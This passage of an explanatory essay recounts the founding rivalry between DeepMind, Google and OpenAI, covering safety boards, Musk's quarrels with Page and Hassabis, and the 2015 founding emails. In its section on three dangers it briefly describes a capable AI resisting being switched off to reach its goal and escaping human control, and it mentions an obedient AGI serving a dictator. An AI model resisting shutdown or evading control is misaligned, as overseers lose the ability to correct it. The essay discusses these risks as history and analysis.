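Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, didn't mind the secrecy. He told The Guardian that a board concerned with the distant future should be done well, even if slowly, and that he couldn't think of another small company that had persuaded a large buyer to set up such a mechanism. That is a fair point about the promise, but it doesn't excuse the result. DeepMind did much better with a second panel, for its work with British hospitals. It named the members, who included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, left them free to criticise it in public, and planned four meetings a year. That panel first met in June 2016 and lasted until Google took over the health business in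 late 2018.

### The charge of a double-cross

OpenAI's launch in December 2015 made Hassabis angry. He had hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in one project, and a second laboratory spoiled that. According to Mallaby, he was also angry because he had invited Musk and Hoffman to the SpaceX meeting in good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him".

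Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans and backed a competitor less than four months later, but it is harder to show that they used the plans to help the competitor. OpenAI needed researchers willing to leave good jobs and donors willing to pay them, and the briefing supplied neither. It could have made both men more anxious about how far ahead DeepMind was. Musk was in touch with Altman about the new laboratory well before the August meeting, so the meeting cannot have given him the idea. Hassabis has a stronger complaint about Musk's silence, because if Musk was already considering a competitor, he should have said so before hearing DeepMind's plans or stayed away.

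Neither man seems to have answered the charge directly. Musk has often explained why he wanted a competitor. He testified in April 2026 that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In July he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total dominance of the field, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He also conceded that OpenAI had helped speed up the race he wanted to slow down. These reasons explain why someone might start OpenAI, but not why he would sit on DeepMind's safety board while thinking about it. He may have felt that he owed little to a board he considered worthless.

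### DeepMind tries to leave

Hoffman's motives look different given his support for DeepMind. Between 2015 and 2017 its founders tried to win independence from Google, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help them. He was therefore willing to support two laboratories outside Google's control, including the company he had supposedly betrayed. At the 2017 rate, his pledge would have covered DeepMind's losses for less than three years. The founders would have needed Google's consent to leave and then much more money, possibly from Google.

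DeepMind's founders and Google kept negotiating for years. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks and rejected the request for more autonomy. One of the founders' proposals was to give DeepMind the same kind of legal structure as a nonprofit. According to people familiar with the plans, the founders reasoned that a single corporation shouldn't control powerful AI. Google replied that the proposal made no sense after all the money it had invested.

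The founders' reasoning was close to what Musk had told Hassabis from the closet in Los Angeles, except that they were worried about control by a corporation rather than by Larry Page. This makes it harder to dismiss Musk's objection to the sale as a losing bidder's resentment, because the founders had chosen Google and knew it from the inside, and they also came to think that its control needed limits. They had asked for some before they sold, and they asked for more after seeing how the first ones worked. Admittedly, the managers of any subsidiary would like more freedom from head office, and a noble reason can help them negotiate for it. The founders' aims also differed from Musk's by the end of 2015. They were trying to protect a leading laboratory from its owner, while he was helping to set up a competing one.

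Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, and Google gave nobody else the title. Three DeepMind engineers then told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was being somewhat absorbed into the rest of the company. One of them called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

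## Two fears: Larry Page's indifference and Demis Hassabis's ambition

When Musk tried to stop the sale of DeepMind, he was worried that Larry Page would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Within about two years, he was complaining at least as much about Demis Hassabis, who he thought might end up ruling humanity. Retellings tend to merge the two complaints into one fear of Google.

### Three different dangers

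Both complaints reflect an older worry that a machine might escape everybody's control. This could happen without anyone intending harm. If an engineer gives a very capable machine a goal, the machine might try to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't reach the goal if they did. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby distinguished this danger from deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity. He admitted that he wasn't very worried about losing control of machines during his first couple of years working on the Hassabis biography, because he saw no reason why a smarter machine would want to harm anyone.

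Musk has talked about runaway machines since at least 2014, and did so again on his first day of testimony in April 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he compared advanced AI to a very smart child whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach it honesty and integrity before then.

That worry applies to any developer of AGI, since a machine that escapes from a nonprofit in San Francisco is just as dangerous as one that escapes from a corporation. To argue that Google in particular must not have AGI, Musk also needed a claim about the people in charge.

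Musk's claim about Page was that an owner who doesn't care whether humanity survives won't spend much money, or give up a lead over competitors, to save it. His fear about Hassabis was that an AGI would work perfectly and obey one person, rather than run out of control. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. An obedient AGI could do all of their jobs, and its owner could also use it to design a better one and stay ahead of everyone else. Brockman and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, called this an AGI dictatorship in an email to Musk on 20 September 2017. They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, but their main purpose was to warn Musk that he could become a dictator himself.

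Musk often conflated these dangers. In April 2016 a New York Times reporter asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears of AI hysterical. Musk pointed to a Microsoft chatbot that had recently begun producing nasty messages, and concluded that no single company or person should control AI. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. But the chatbot was an example of a machine misbehaving, which Microsoft could not have prevented by sharing it more widely.

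### The argument beside the fire pit

The best-known evidence about Page is an argument he had with Musk at one of Musk's birthday parties. In the account by Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit after dinner in the Napa Valley. Page spoke in a whisper because of a vocal cord condition, and some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to hear him. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that humanity was then doomed. Page eventually called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

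Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human, I fucking like humanity, dude," according to the Business Insider account that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). His reply doesn't address Page's question of why being human should matter so much.

Isaacson gives the fullest account of Page's reasoning. Musk said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that people shouldn't let it go out. Page thought this was sentimental. If a machine could be conscious too, he asked, why would its consciousness be worth any less? His accusation of speciesism follows from that question. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s while arguing against the mistreatment of animals, and defined it as a prejudice in favour of one's own species and against others. Singer argued that suffering matters because of how it feels,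 whichever animal feels it. Page extended the idea to digital minds, which didn't exist at the time.

His position is somewhat persuasive. If intelligent life lasts for another million years, it will probably change beyond recognition with or without computers, and few people regret that *Homo sapiens* replaced earlier kinds of human. Someone who insists that the future must always belong to beings like us has to explain which of our features are worth keeping. If those features are love, curiosity or the ability to enjoy music, a machine might have them too.

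The physicist Max Tegmark reported a similar argument from Page in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. As summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a post about a Wall Street Journal essay, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought it would be wrong to hold digital minds back. According to the essay, a small minority of people in the field, some of them influential, are similarly untroubled by the thought of AI pushing humanity aside.

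Musk's side has defenders too. *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (Spiked, 2023) asks why anyone would not be a speciesist, and argues that the word is just a new and hostile name for humanism. It treats Singer and the philosopher A. C. Grayling, who doubts that humans are entitled to draw the boundaries of morality, as symptoms of lost faith in humanity. The article will please people who already agree, but it mostly restates the belief that Page was questioning.

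There are better replies, and they don't depend on thinking that humans are special. One is that nobody knows whether a machine would feel anything, which was a condition in Page's question to Musk. If machines feel nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain nobody to enjoy it. Another concerns Page's remark that the best intelligence would win. Competition for resources rewards skill at getting resources, which doesn't make the winner morally good. And even if the machines were conscious and admirable, the people alive at the time could reasonably object to being killed to make room for them, since beings can matter equally, as two children do, without one being able to replace the other.

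Page could answer the last point by saying that he expected people to merge with machines, not to die. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), Musk himself testified that Page had predicted a utopia. If Page expected a utopia, he wasn't indifferent to how things turned out. He and Musk disagreed about whether powerful AI would go well for people, and about how bad it would be if machines replaced them. Musk mainly reports the second disagreement, which makes Page sound much worse than if he had simply been too optimistic.

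Page has not publicly given his own account of the argument. The closest thing to one is a TED interview in March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, in which he talked enthusiastically about DeepMind's Atari program. Andrés's *Larry Page Once Considered Giving Elon Musk His Fortune to Colonize Mars* recounts that Page also said he might leave his money to Musk to pay for settling Mars. Musk wanted to settle Mars to protect humanity from extinction. It would be odd for a man who didn't care whether humans survived to consider spending his fortune on that, though he may just have admired the ambition.

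The evidence that Page held roughly the views Musk describes is fairly good, because Tegmark published his account long before the lawsuit and the party guests gave theirs separately. Tegmark is not neutral, since Musk had given his institute $10 million for AI safety research, but he presented Page's view with some sympathy. The evidence that those views led Page to neglect safety at Google is much weaker, and consists largely of Musk's impression. In 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that "at least my perception" was that Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough, as Fortune reported, and that Page wanted to build a "digital god" as soon as possible.

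### 2013 or 2015?

Isaacson dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013, but Metz and colleagues date it to his 44th birthday party in July 2015. Musk testified that the conversation took place in 2015.

The later date, 2015, is more likely. Metz and colleagues had two guests to ask, and their details (a three-day party at a resort, a safety board meeting about a month afterwards) fit that summer. Page was also still praising Musk publicly in his TED interview in spring 2014, which makes a serious break in 2013 less likely. If Tegmark heard the argument himself, as his account suggests, that also points to 2015, because he only began working with Musk on AI safety around the end of 2014. Slashdot dates the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out, but Musk and Page were no longer speaking by then.

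Isaacson may still be partly right. Musk and Page had been arguing about AI late at night for years, and Page did attend Musk's 2013 party, where he approached Hassabis about buying DeepMind. They could easily have had much the same argument at both parties. Anyone who remembered Page's views and the party, but not the year, could then have placed the famous insult at the wrong party.

The date of the quarrel affects how much it can explain. If Page insulted Musk in June 2013, Musk had a personal reason to oppose the sale that winter, and his words to Hassabis from the closet about keeping AI away from "Larry" make more sense. But in that case he waited two years before helping to start a laboratory. If the insult came in July 2015, it was close enough to OpenAI's launch to look like a cause, but Altman had already proposed the laboratory in May, and Musk had agreed to an outline of its governance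 by 24 June.

This casts doubt on the most quoted sentence of Musk's testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Musk gave only the year of the quarrel. If it happened in July, as Metz and colleagues report, he had agreed to the plan before Page insulted him. In that case, the insult may have made him keener, more generous or more willing to confront Google, but it can't have been the reason the laboratory exists.

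His earlier account is easier to believe. Musk told Carlson in 2023 that OpenAI existed because he used to stay at Page's house, talking to him about AI safety late into the night, and had concluded that Page wasn't worried enough. A worry that built up over many evenings could have been there in May 2015. Musk also told CNBC that year that Google was closed and for-profit, and that the profit motive could be dangerous, a reason that had nothing to do with Page's philosophy. By the time he testified, he had reduced all this to a single insult, which made a better story for a jury.

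### Who ended the friendship

Musk has also given two explanations for why he and Page stopped speaking. Metz and colleagues report that Musk later called the insult "the last straw", and that the friendship ended soon after the party. But both men still attended the meeting of DeepMind's safety board in August.

Musk gave a different reason in his deposition on 26 September 2025, which PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes. He called Sutskever the most crucial of OpenAI's recruits and said that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, had done everything they could to keep him. Musk said Sutskever's decision to leave was "what ended the friendship with Larry Page". He confirmed to the lawyer that Page still wasn't talking to him ten years later.

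*How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) reported before the lawsuit that Page "refused to hang out" with Musk after Musk took Google's star employee, so Musk didn't invent this for the case. The deposition did help him slightly, since a lost friendship was one more thing he had given up for OpenAI. But he was under oath, and losing an important researcher to a friend's new company is a more ordinary reason to stop speaking to that friend than a philosophical disagreement at a party. Page also had less reason than Musk to be offended by the argument, because Page was the one who delivered the insult.

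If the deposition is right, Musk helped to set up a competitor first, and Page then ended their friendship because of whom it hired. The usual story is that the two men fell out before they became competitors.

### "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

Brockman is the main witness to how Musk talked about Hassabis in private. He testified in May 2026 that Musk had brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated", according to Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, a repost of a Verge report. Brockman also described a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, probably the one in Menlo Park in the summer of 2015. The first question he remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

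Brockman was a defendant, and his testimony that Musk was obsessed with Google's chief AI scientist helped his side. OpenAI's lawyers were telling the jury that Musk had cared about beating Google, not about running a charity. Brockman was also recalling the question at dinner from more than ten years earlier. But Musk's own emails support the general picture. In 2016 he told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming". He compared the competition to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play in a miniature stadium.

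The most famous of these emails dates from 22 February 2016. Brockman had asked how much OpenAI should pay new researchers, and Musk told him to offer more. Musk wrote that DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless OpenAI hired the best people in the world, and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". A DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", he wrote, because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

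PC Gamer takes the "one mind" to be Hassabis's, but it could equally be a machine's. Three days earlier, Musk had written to the same people that he expected the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind", clearly meaning an AI, to pass 10% within two or three years. Musk's reference to "their" philosophy also suggests that he meant the company rather than one man. On this reading, he feared that DeepMind would build a single machine with nothing to keep it in check. That danger differs from a human dictator, though it would call for some of the same remedies. Musk may not have been distinguishing between the two, since he was writing about salaries, after midnight.

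Brockman and Sutskever were clearer in a September 2017 email, in which they wrote about Hassabis creating a dictatorship. They had worked with Musk for almost two years and presumably knew what he feared, so their email is the best evidence that he feared Hassabis as a possible ruler and not just as a fast competitor. However, they gave no reason for thinking that Hassabis would do it, and the comparison was useful to them because they were trying to persuade Musk that nobody, including him, should have that much power.

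### Zilis asks Musk to slow him down

Shivon Zilis had worked for Musk on AI at Tesla, OpenAI and his brain-implant company Neuralink since 2017, and now has four children with him. On 16 February 2018, days before Musk's departure from OpenAI's board took effect, she wrote to him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She could see no other action that was clearly good. She said Musk underestimated his ability to influence Hassabis and that it would be irresponsible not to find a way to slow him or "alter his path".

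Musk replied that they should talk by phone that night, and added, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way." Zilis wrote that she would like to make the case anyway and would sleep better for having tried. No record of the call has become public.

An earlier email suggests that Zilis meant something much milder than PC Gamer implies when it compares her tone to a mob boss's. *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) describes a list of ideas she sent Musk, apparently in late 2017, when he was thinking of building an AI laboratory inside Tesla. One was to "find a way to get Demis". She thought Hassabis admired Musk and was not immoral, "just amoral", and that he might think about humanity more if he spent time around Musk. She had wanted to hire Hassabis, or at least bring him under Musk's influence, and her request three months later to slow him down may have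 meant much the same thing.

"Amoral" is also a strange word for a would-be dictator. A man who needs reminding to think about humanity sounds more like Page as Musk saw him. By 2018, people around Musk seem to have feared Hassabis without agreeing on what he would do.

Zilis also passed on rumours, some from Altman, that certain DeepMind employees distrusted Hassabis and held conversations he could not access. This is hearsay from people at a competing laboratory. She named no employee in the passage that became public, and reports of the trial mention none who confirmed the story, which could easily have come from one disgruntled person looking for a new job. The rumours show what Musk was hearing in 2018, but they don't establish what was happening at DeepMind.

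### What the fear rested on

According to Mallaby, Musk called Hassabis an evil genius and cited his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Hassabis's old studio, Elixir, did make the game, in which the player runs a villain's secret island base and tries to take over the world. Musk may have been joking, but if the game was part of his reason for fearing Hassabis, it was a silly one.

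Musk had some better reasons to fear Hassabis. DeepMind was ahead, and Hassabis openly wanted to be the first to build AGI. He was also extremely persuasive. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that colleagues at Elixir called Hassabis "the Jedi" because people believed whatever he told them, and that investors once funded a game even though it had crashed during the demonstration. Hearing him describe his plans over dinner might well have alarmed Musk. Hassabis had also turned down Musk's offer for DeepMind, and according to Mallaby, Musk was still bitter about it a year later.

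The most serious reason was that Hassabis, according to Mallaby, shared the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. The word comes from Nick Bostrom, who used it for a world in which one decision-maker has no equals. In Hassabis's less grand version, the best scientists would work together in a secluded research centre and finish the job carefully, without competitors.

The case for this single-project view is that having only one project avoids a race. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart and a proper safety test takes six months. If the leader runs the test and the other laboratory doesn't, the leader finishes second, so both have a reason to skip it. A single laboratory can pause for months or even years without being overtaken. It can also put its best people on safety, because it doesn't need them to keep up with a rival.

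Nobody outside such a project could check it. If its leaders made a mistake about safety, no second team would notice, and if they succeeded, they would have the only AGI in the world. Somebody would have to be in charge, and Hassabis already ran the strongest candidate for the project. "One mind to rule the world" is a hostile but not absurd summary of the plan, because an attempt to prevent recklessness would create the kind of power that Musk feared.

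Comparisons with the atomic bomb made Hassabis's ambition more alarming. Mallaby told his audience that Hassabis liked the location of DeepMind's first London office because the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a crossing on the corner. He summed up Hassabis's attitude as "we are the new Manhattan Project". That project was secret, and it left one country with a weapon nobody else had. But Altman made the same comparison when he first proposed his own laboratory to Musk, and Musk didn't conclude from it that Altman was evil.

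### Page's employee

Each of the two outcomes Musk feared also made the other less likely. Page and Brin together held a majority of the votes in Google, and Google owned DeepMind. If Google really controlled DeepMind, Hassabis couldn't make himself dictator, because Google could dismiss him, and the person to worry about was Page. If Hassabis could keep AGI out of Google's hands, Page's opinions about digital life mattered much less. Musk could still reasonably worry about both outcomes, since he didn't know which would happen.

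The ban on military use that Hassabis set as a condition of the sale is good evidence that he didn't want power for himself, because someone planning to rule the world would be unlikely to give up weapons in advance. The safety board he also required is weaker evidence, although his conditions are often taken as proof. If all three DeepMind founders sat on the board, as Hodson's source claimed, it would have given control of AGI to a group that included Hassabis, and someone who distrusted him could see that as his way of keeping control.

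But the sale counts against that suspicion, because people who want power above everything else usually negotiate harder. Hassabis gave up ownership of DeepMind to get more computers, and with it the final say over how anyone used the technology. He didn't keep the weapons ban either. According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Google now sells services that include DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel.

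### What Hassabis has said

Hassabis argued with Musk directly about OpenAI at least once. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, he emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then objected to OpenAI's talk of giving its work away. He wrote that making powerful AI freely available wouldn't magically solve the safety problem and could be "actually very dangerous".

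This fits the single-project view, and a suspicious reader could add that the leading laboratory had an obvious interest in keeping AI closed. But Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever largely conceded the point the same morning, replying that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered, "Yup." He privately accepted much of what Hassabis had said about the limits of openness, even as he publicly promoted it as the alternative to Google.

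At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Fortune editor suggested to Hassabis that Musk and Altman had joined forces because they feared a Google monopoly after the DeepMind sale. "I guess there's all these sort of butterfly effects that happen," he said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He thought AlphaGo's success was partly responsible, and said that OpenAI's founders had watched its match and "wanted a piece of that action". But AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months after the founders announced OpenAI. The match may have brought OpenAI money and recruits, but it can't explain the founding. The editor didn't ask whether anyone had feared Hassabis personally, and Hassabis didn't address it.

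Hassabis's answer to the charge that he wants sole control has to be inferred from what he says about governing AI in general. In a 2026 interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he called for an international body, perhaps modelled on the one for atomic energy. Government safety institutes would test the leading laboratories' systems, including Google's, for dangerous traits such as the ability to deceive, so outsiders could see that somebody independent had checked them. Mallaby told the podcaster Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis has wanted something like this for quite a long time and often cites CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly.

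A project modeled on CERN would still be a single project, but governments would own it and no one person could use it to rule. If this was what Hassabis had in mind in 2015, Musk badly misjudged him. His recent statements don't establish whether it was, because circumstances have changed. In 2026 Google DeepMind was one of three or four leading laboratories, and a laboratory gives up less by calling for everyone to be inspected when it no longer expects to be the only one in the lead. It is also easy to support an international body that doesn't exist. But Hassabis had asked for outside oversight before the sale, when DeepMind had few serious competitors.

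Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes Musk as obsessed with the thought of Hassabis and his bosses dominating AI, and Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases. Hassabis's career supports this description of him. Under him, DeepMind spent years working on predicting the shapes of proteins, which won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the lab gave the results away. Someone seeking a dictatorship would be unlikely to choose this work. Overconfidence is the more plausible charge against him, since he could want to cure diseases and still be too sure that he should be the one to build AGI.

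No email, exhibit or testimony made public so far shows Hassabis planning to seize power. The lawsuit was unlikely to produce such evidence, because he wasn't a party to it and the lawyers were collecting OpenAI's papers, not DeepMind's. But several of his former colleagues now work for competitors, and none seems to have described such a plan either.

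## What the founding emails of 2015 say about Google and DeepMind

The emails in which Musk and Altman planned OpenAI show little of this fear of particular men. Neither writer mentions Page or Hassabis in the 2015 messages released in 2024, or in those that The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes. They do mention Google in the first message, and DeepMind from November onward.

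### Altman's question

Altman emailed Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015 under the subject line "question". Internal Tech Emails' newsletter post *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange from the court record. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. He suggested that some kind of nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, and that the staff could be paid like start-up employees if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

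*What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a 2023 podcast interview in which Musk called himself the "prime mover" behind OpenAI. In the published emails, however, Altman made the proposal and Musk replied in four words. They may have discussed the idea earlier, but no published message shows it.

Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes the email as a sign that Altman himself was worried about Google. He may have been, but he may also have picked an argument he knew would appeal to Musk. He named Google and not DeepMind. Google had owned DeepMind for sixteen months, so he could have meant both, but it also had Google Brain, and someone worried only about Brain could have written the same sentence. The email is therefore weak evidence that the purchase of DeepMind influenced his proposal.

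### The argument and its missing steps

Altman's reasoning takes up only a few lines:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. So somebody will build it.
3. It would be better if somebody other than Google built it first.
4. So Y Combinator should perhaps try.

The last step of Altman's argument depends on premises he left out, namely that a new laboratory has a real chance of beating Google, that it is likely to behave better if it wins, and that the attempt will not do more harm than good.

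A little algebra shows how these fit together. Let g be the chance that things go well if Google builds AGI first, and n the chance if the new laboratory does. Let p be the chance that the new laboratory wins, and c the amount by which a race lowers the chance of a good result, whoever wins. If Google would otherwise have been first, starting the laboratory helps only when

p · (n − g) > c

Suppose the newcomer has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its victory would raise the chance of a good result from 60% to 70%. Starting the project then raises the chance of a good result by two percentage points. If the race it sets off lowers that chance by three points, the project is harmful overall, even though a win by the newcomer would be better than a win by Google. Altman doesn't consider the harm from a race in his email.

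### Could anyone have stopped it?

Altman's own numbers give a reason to doubt his first premise. If hiring many of the best 50 researchers would put a start-up in contention, then AI depended on a very small group, and small groups of scientists have stopped work before. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. Their colleagues largely respected it until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Altman could answer that the work resumed within months, which is roughly what he expected of AI. He could add that another 50 people would eventually have taken over, perhaps in China, using computers that anyone could buy.

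Altman also addressed only whether AI could be stopped for ever, when the more important question was whether it could be delayed. A ten-year delay might be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control the machines. Altman did promise that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and in June he was planning a public letter on the subject. But he wanted to get the laboratory going first and release the letter afterwards, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

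Predictions of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that until somebody solves the safety problem, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race", Local News Matters reported. Each company can then point to the others as proof that AI is coming anyway. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of the messages, argued that DeepMind had no real competition until Musk helped to create some.

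Altman could reply that staying out wouldn't have stopped Google. That is a good answer for an ordinary start-up, whose absence nobody would notice, but it is weaker for Altman because he thought he could recruit most of the best people in the field. He could have asked them to agree on limits instead of asking them to build AI faster.

### Why Google?

Altman gave no reason for singling out Google. His phrase "someone other than Google" would include Facebook, Baidu and any army, so he presumably meant that Google was closest to succeeding. Musk gave a fuller explanation in his 2023 interview, saying that Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and practically unlimited money and computing power. The fraction can't be right if it includes university researchers, though he may have been thinking of the well-known specialists in neural networks.

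The argument has some tension because it requires Google to be far enough ahead to be dangerous, but not so far that a newcomer couldn't overtake it. Altman could resolve this by saying that Google's lead consisted largely of people, who could resign. His plan to recruit the top researchers makes sense only on that assumption.

He also had to assume that the newcomer would behave better. Nando de Freitas, who spent more than a decade at DeepMind, called the founders' emails' picture of the company rubbish, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). De Freitas was working for Microsoft by then and had no obvious commercial reason to defend a Google laboratory, though he may have felt loyal to his old colleagues. DeepMind's founders had demanded a safety board and a ban on military use, and in May 2015 Altman had nothing comparable to offer.

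Altman could have pointed out that DeepMind's board had yet to meet. The best reason in the email for expecting a newcomer to be more careful is that a nonprofit has no shareholders, whereas Google's directors answer to shareholders who generally want products and profits soon. Altman didn't need to think badly of anyone at DeepMind to make this argument. But he weakened it in the same sentence by proposing a start-up's rewards for staff "if it works", which would give them much the same incentive to hurry.

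### Five people in charge

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a five-point plan that solved this problem. Researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. The laboratory's purpose would be to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the "distributed version of the future" and said it seemed the safest. He wanted to begin with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters.

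A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. The version of the email released in 2024 hides three names, but The Verge lists all five from the trial exhibit: Altman, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

"Distributed" therefore described who would use the AI, not who would control it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders didn't want any one person to control AGI, and a committee of five does fit that aim. But five rich men from the American technology industry are not much more representative of humanity than one, and two of them had helped found companies that were doing their own AI research.

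Musk replied late that night, "Agree on all." One of the five points was a question about how involved he wanted to be, so he probably wasn't considering each point carefully. His reply shows that he backed the project by 24 June, but not why, and Altman's plan doesn't mention Google or DeepMind.

By October Altman was suggesting that they start with a commitment of $100 million. He hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" and doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. He also proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as the first members and perhaps three more within a year. It would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, like the second key needed to launch a missile. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

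The published emails don't show that OpenAI's founders borrowed the idea of a board from DeepMind, although Musk had attended the only meeting of DeepMind's safety board two months earlier, in August. Altman proposed the idea, and neither man mentions that meeting. The emails also don't support Hassabis's accusation of a double-cross. The boards had different purposes, since DeepMind's founders wanted outsiders to restrain the company's owner, while Altman and Musk would have been restraining themselves.

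On 20 November Altman gave the power to OpenAI's ordinary board instead. It would consist of himself, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to be elected later. The bylaws required the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity, but they would not have stopped anyone from building AGI.

### Was profit the objection?

In his answer that day, Musk instead said he wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator and thought it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in its December post to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the beginning. At the trial, its lawyer William Savitt also asked Musk about his 2015 emails on the subject. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported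 that Musk repeatedly pushed back during the cross-examination.

The message also complicates Musk's explanation of what was wrong with Google. He told CNBC in 2023 that the profit motive could be dangerous there, yet three weeks before OpenAI's launch he thought it might suit OpenAI to be an ordinary company. He soon changed his mind, and in another November email he recommended an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under the American tax code. He probably cared less about the profit motive than about who controlled the technology, and saw the legal structure as a practical matter, though he may have become convinced of the danger of profit in those few days.

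### A billion dollars

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He and Altman were planning to raise $100 million. Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead, to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." His concern about the smaller figure was reasonable, since $100 million was about a sixth of what Google had probably paid for DeepMind alone.

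By OpenAI's count in March 2024, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everybody else, or around 14% of the billion if both figures are close to the actual amounts. OpenAI published those numbers in response to Musk's lawsuit, but it is clear from the email itself that he chose the billion-dollar figure for how it would sound.

In this message, Musk used Google and Facebook as measures of how much a serious laboratory spends. Facebook had failed to buy DeepMind and had built up its own research group, so Musk would have had the same problem with the $100 million even if Google's bid had failed too.

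### Freemind

At about the same time, in the email about the charity, Musk proposed naming the laboratory "Freemind" because it would convey that they were creating digital intelligence "freely available to all", which he called "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The Verge dates the email only to November. Musk mentions a great call with Brockman in it, and Brockman thanked him for a call on 22 November, so he probably wrote it that day.

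The ring comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where it gives its owner power over everyone who wears a lesser ring. Tolkien's heroes decide that nobody can be trusted with it and destroy it. Musk planned to make something equally powerful and give it to everybody.

This email is the trial's most important addition to the record of 2015. In the 2015 messages released earlier, DeepMind came up only as a competitor for staff. The Decoder wrote in 2024 that Musk had been worried about Google and DeepMind from the outset, but the email it quoted was from February 2016, after OpenAI's launch. In the Freemind message, sent before the launch, Musk describes the new laboratory as DeepMind's opposite. He was writing privately to a partner who was already committed, so he had little reason to exaggerate.

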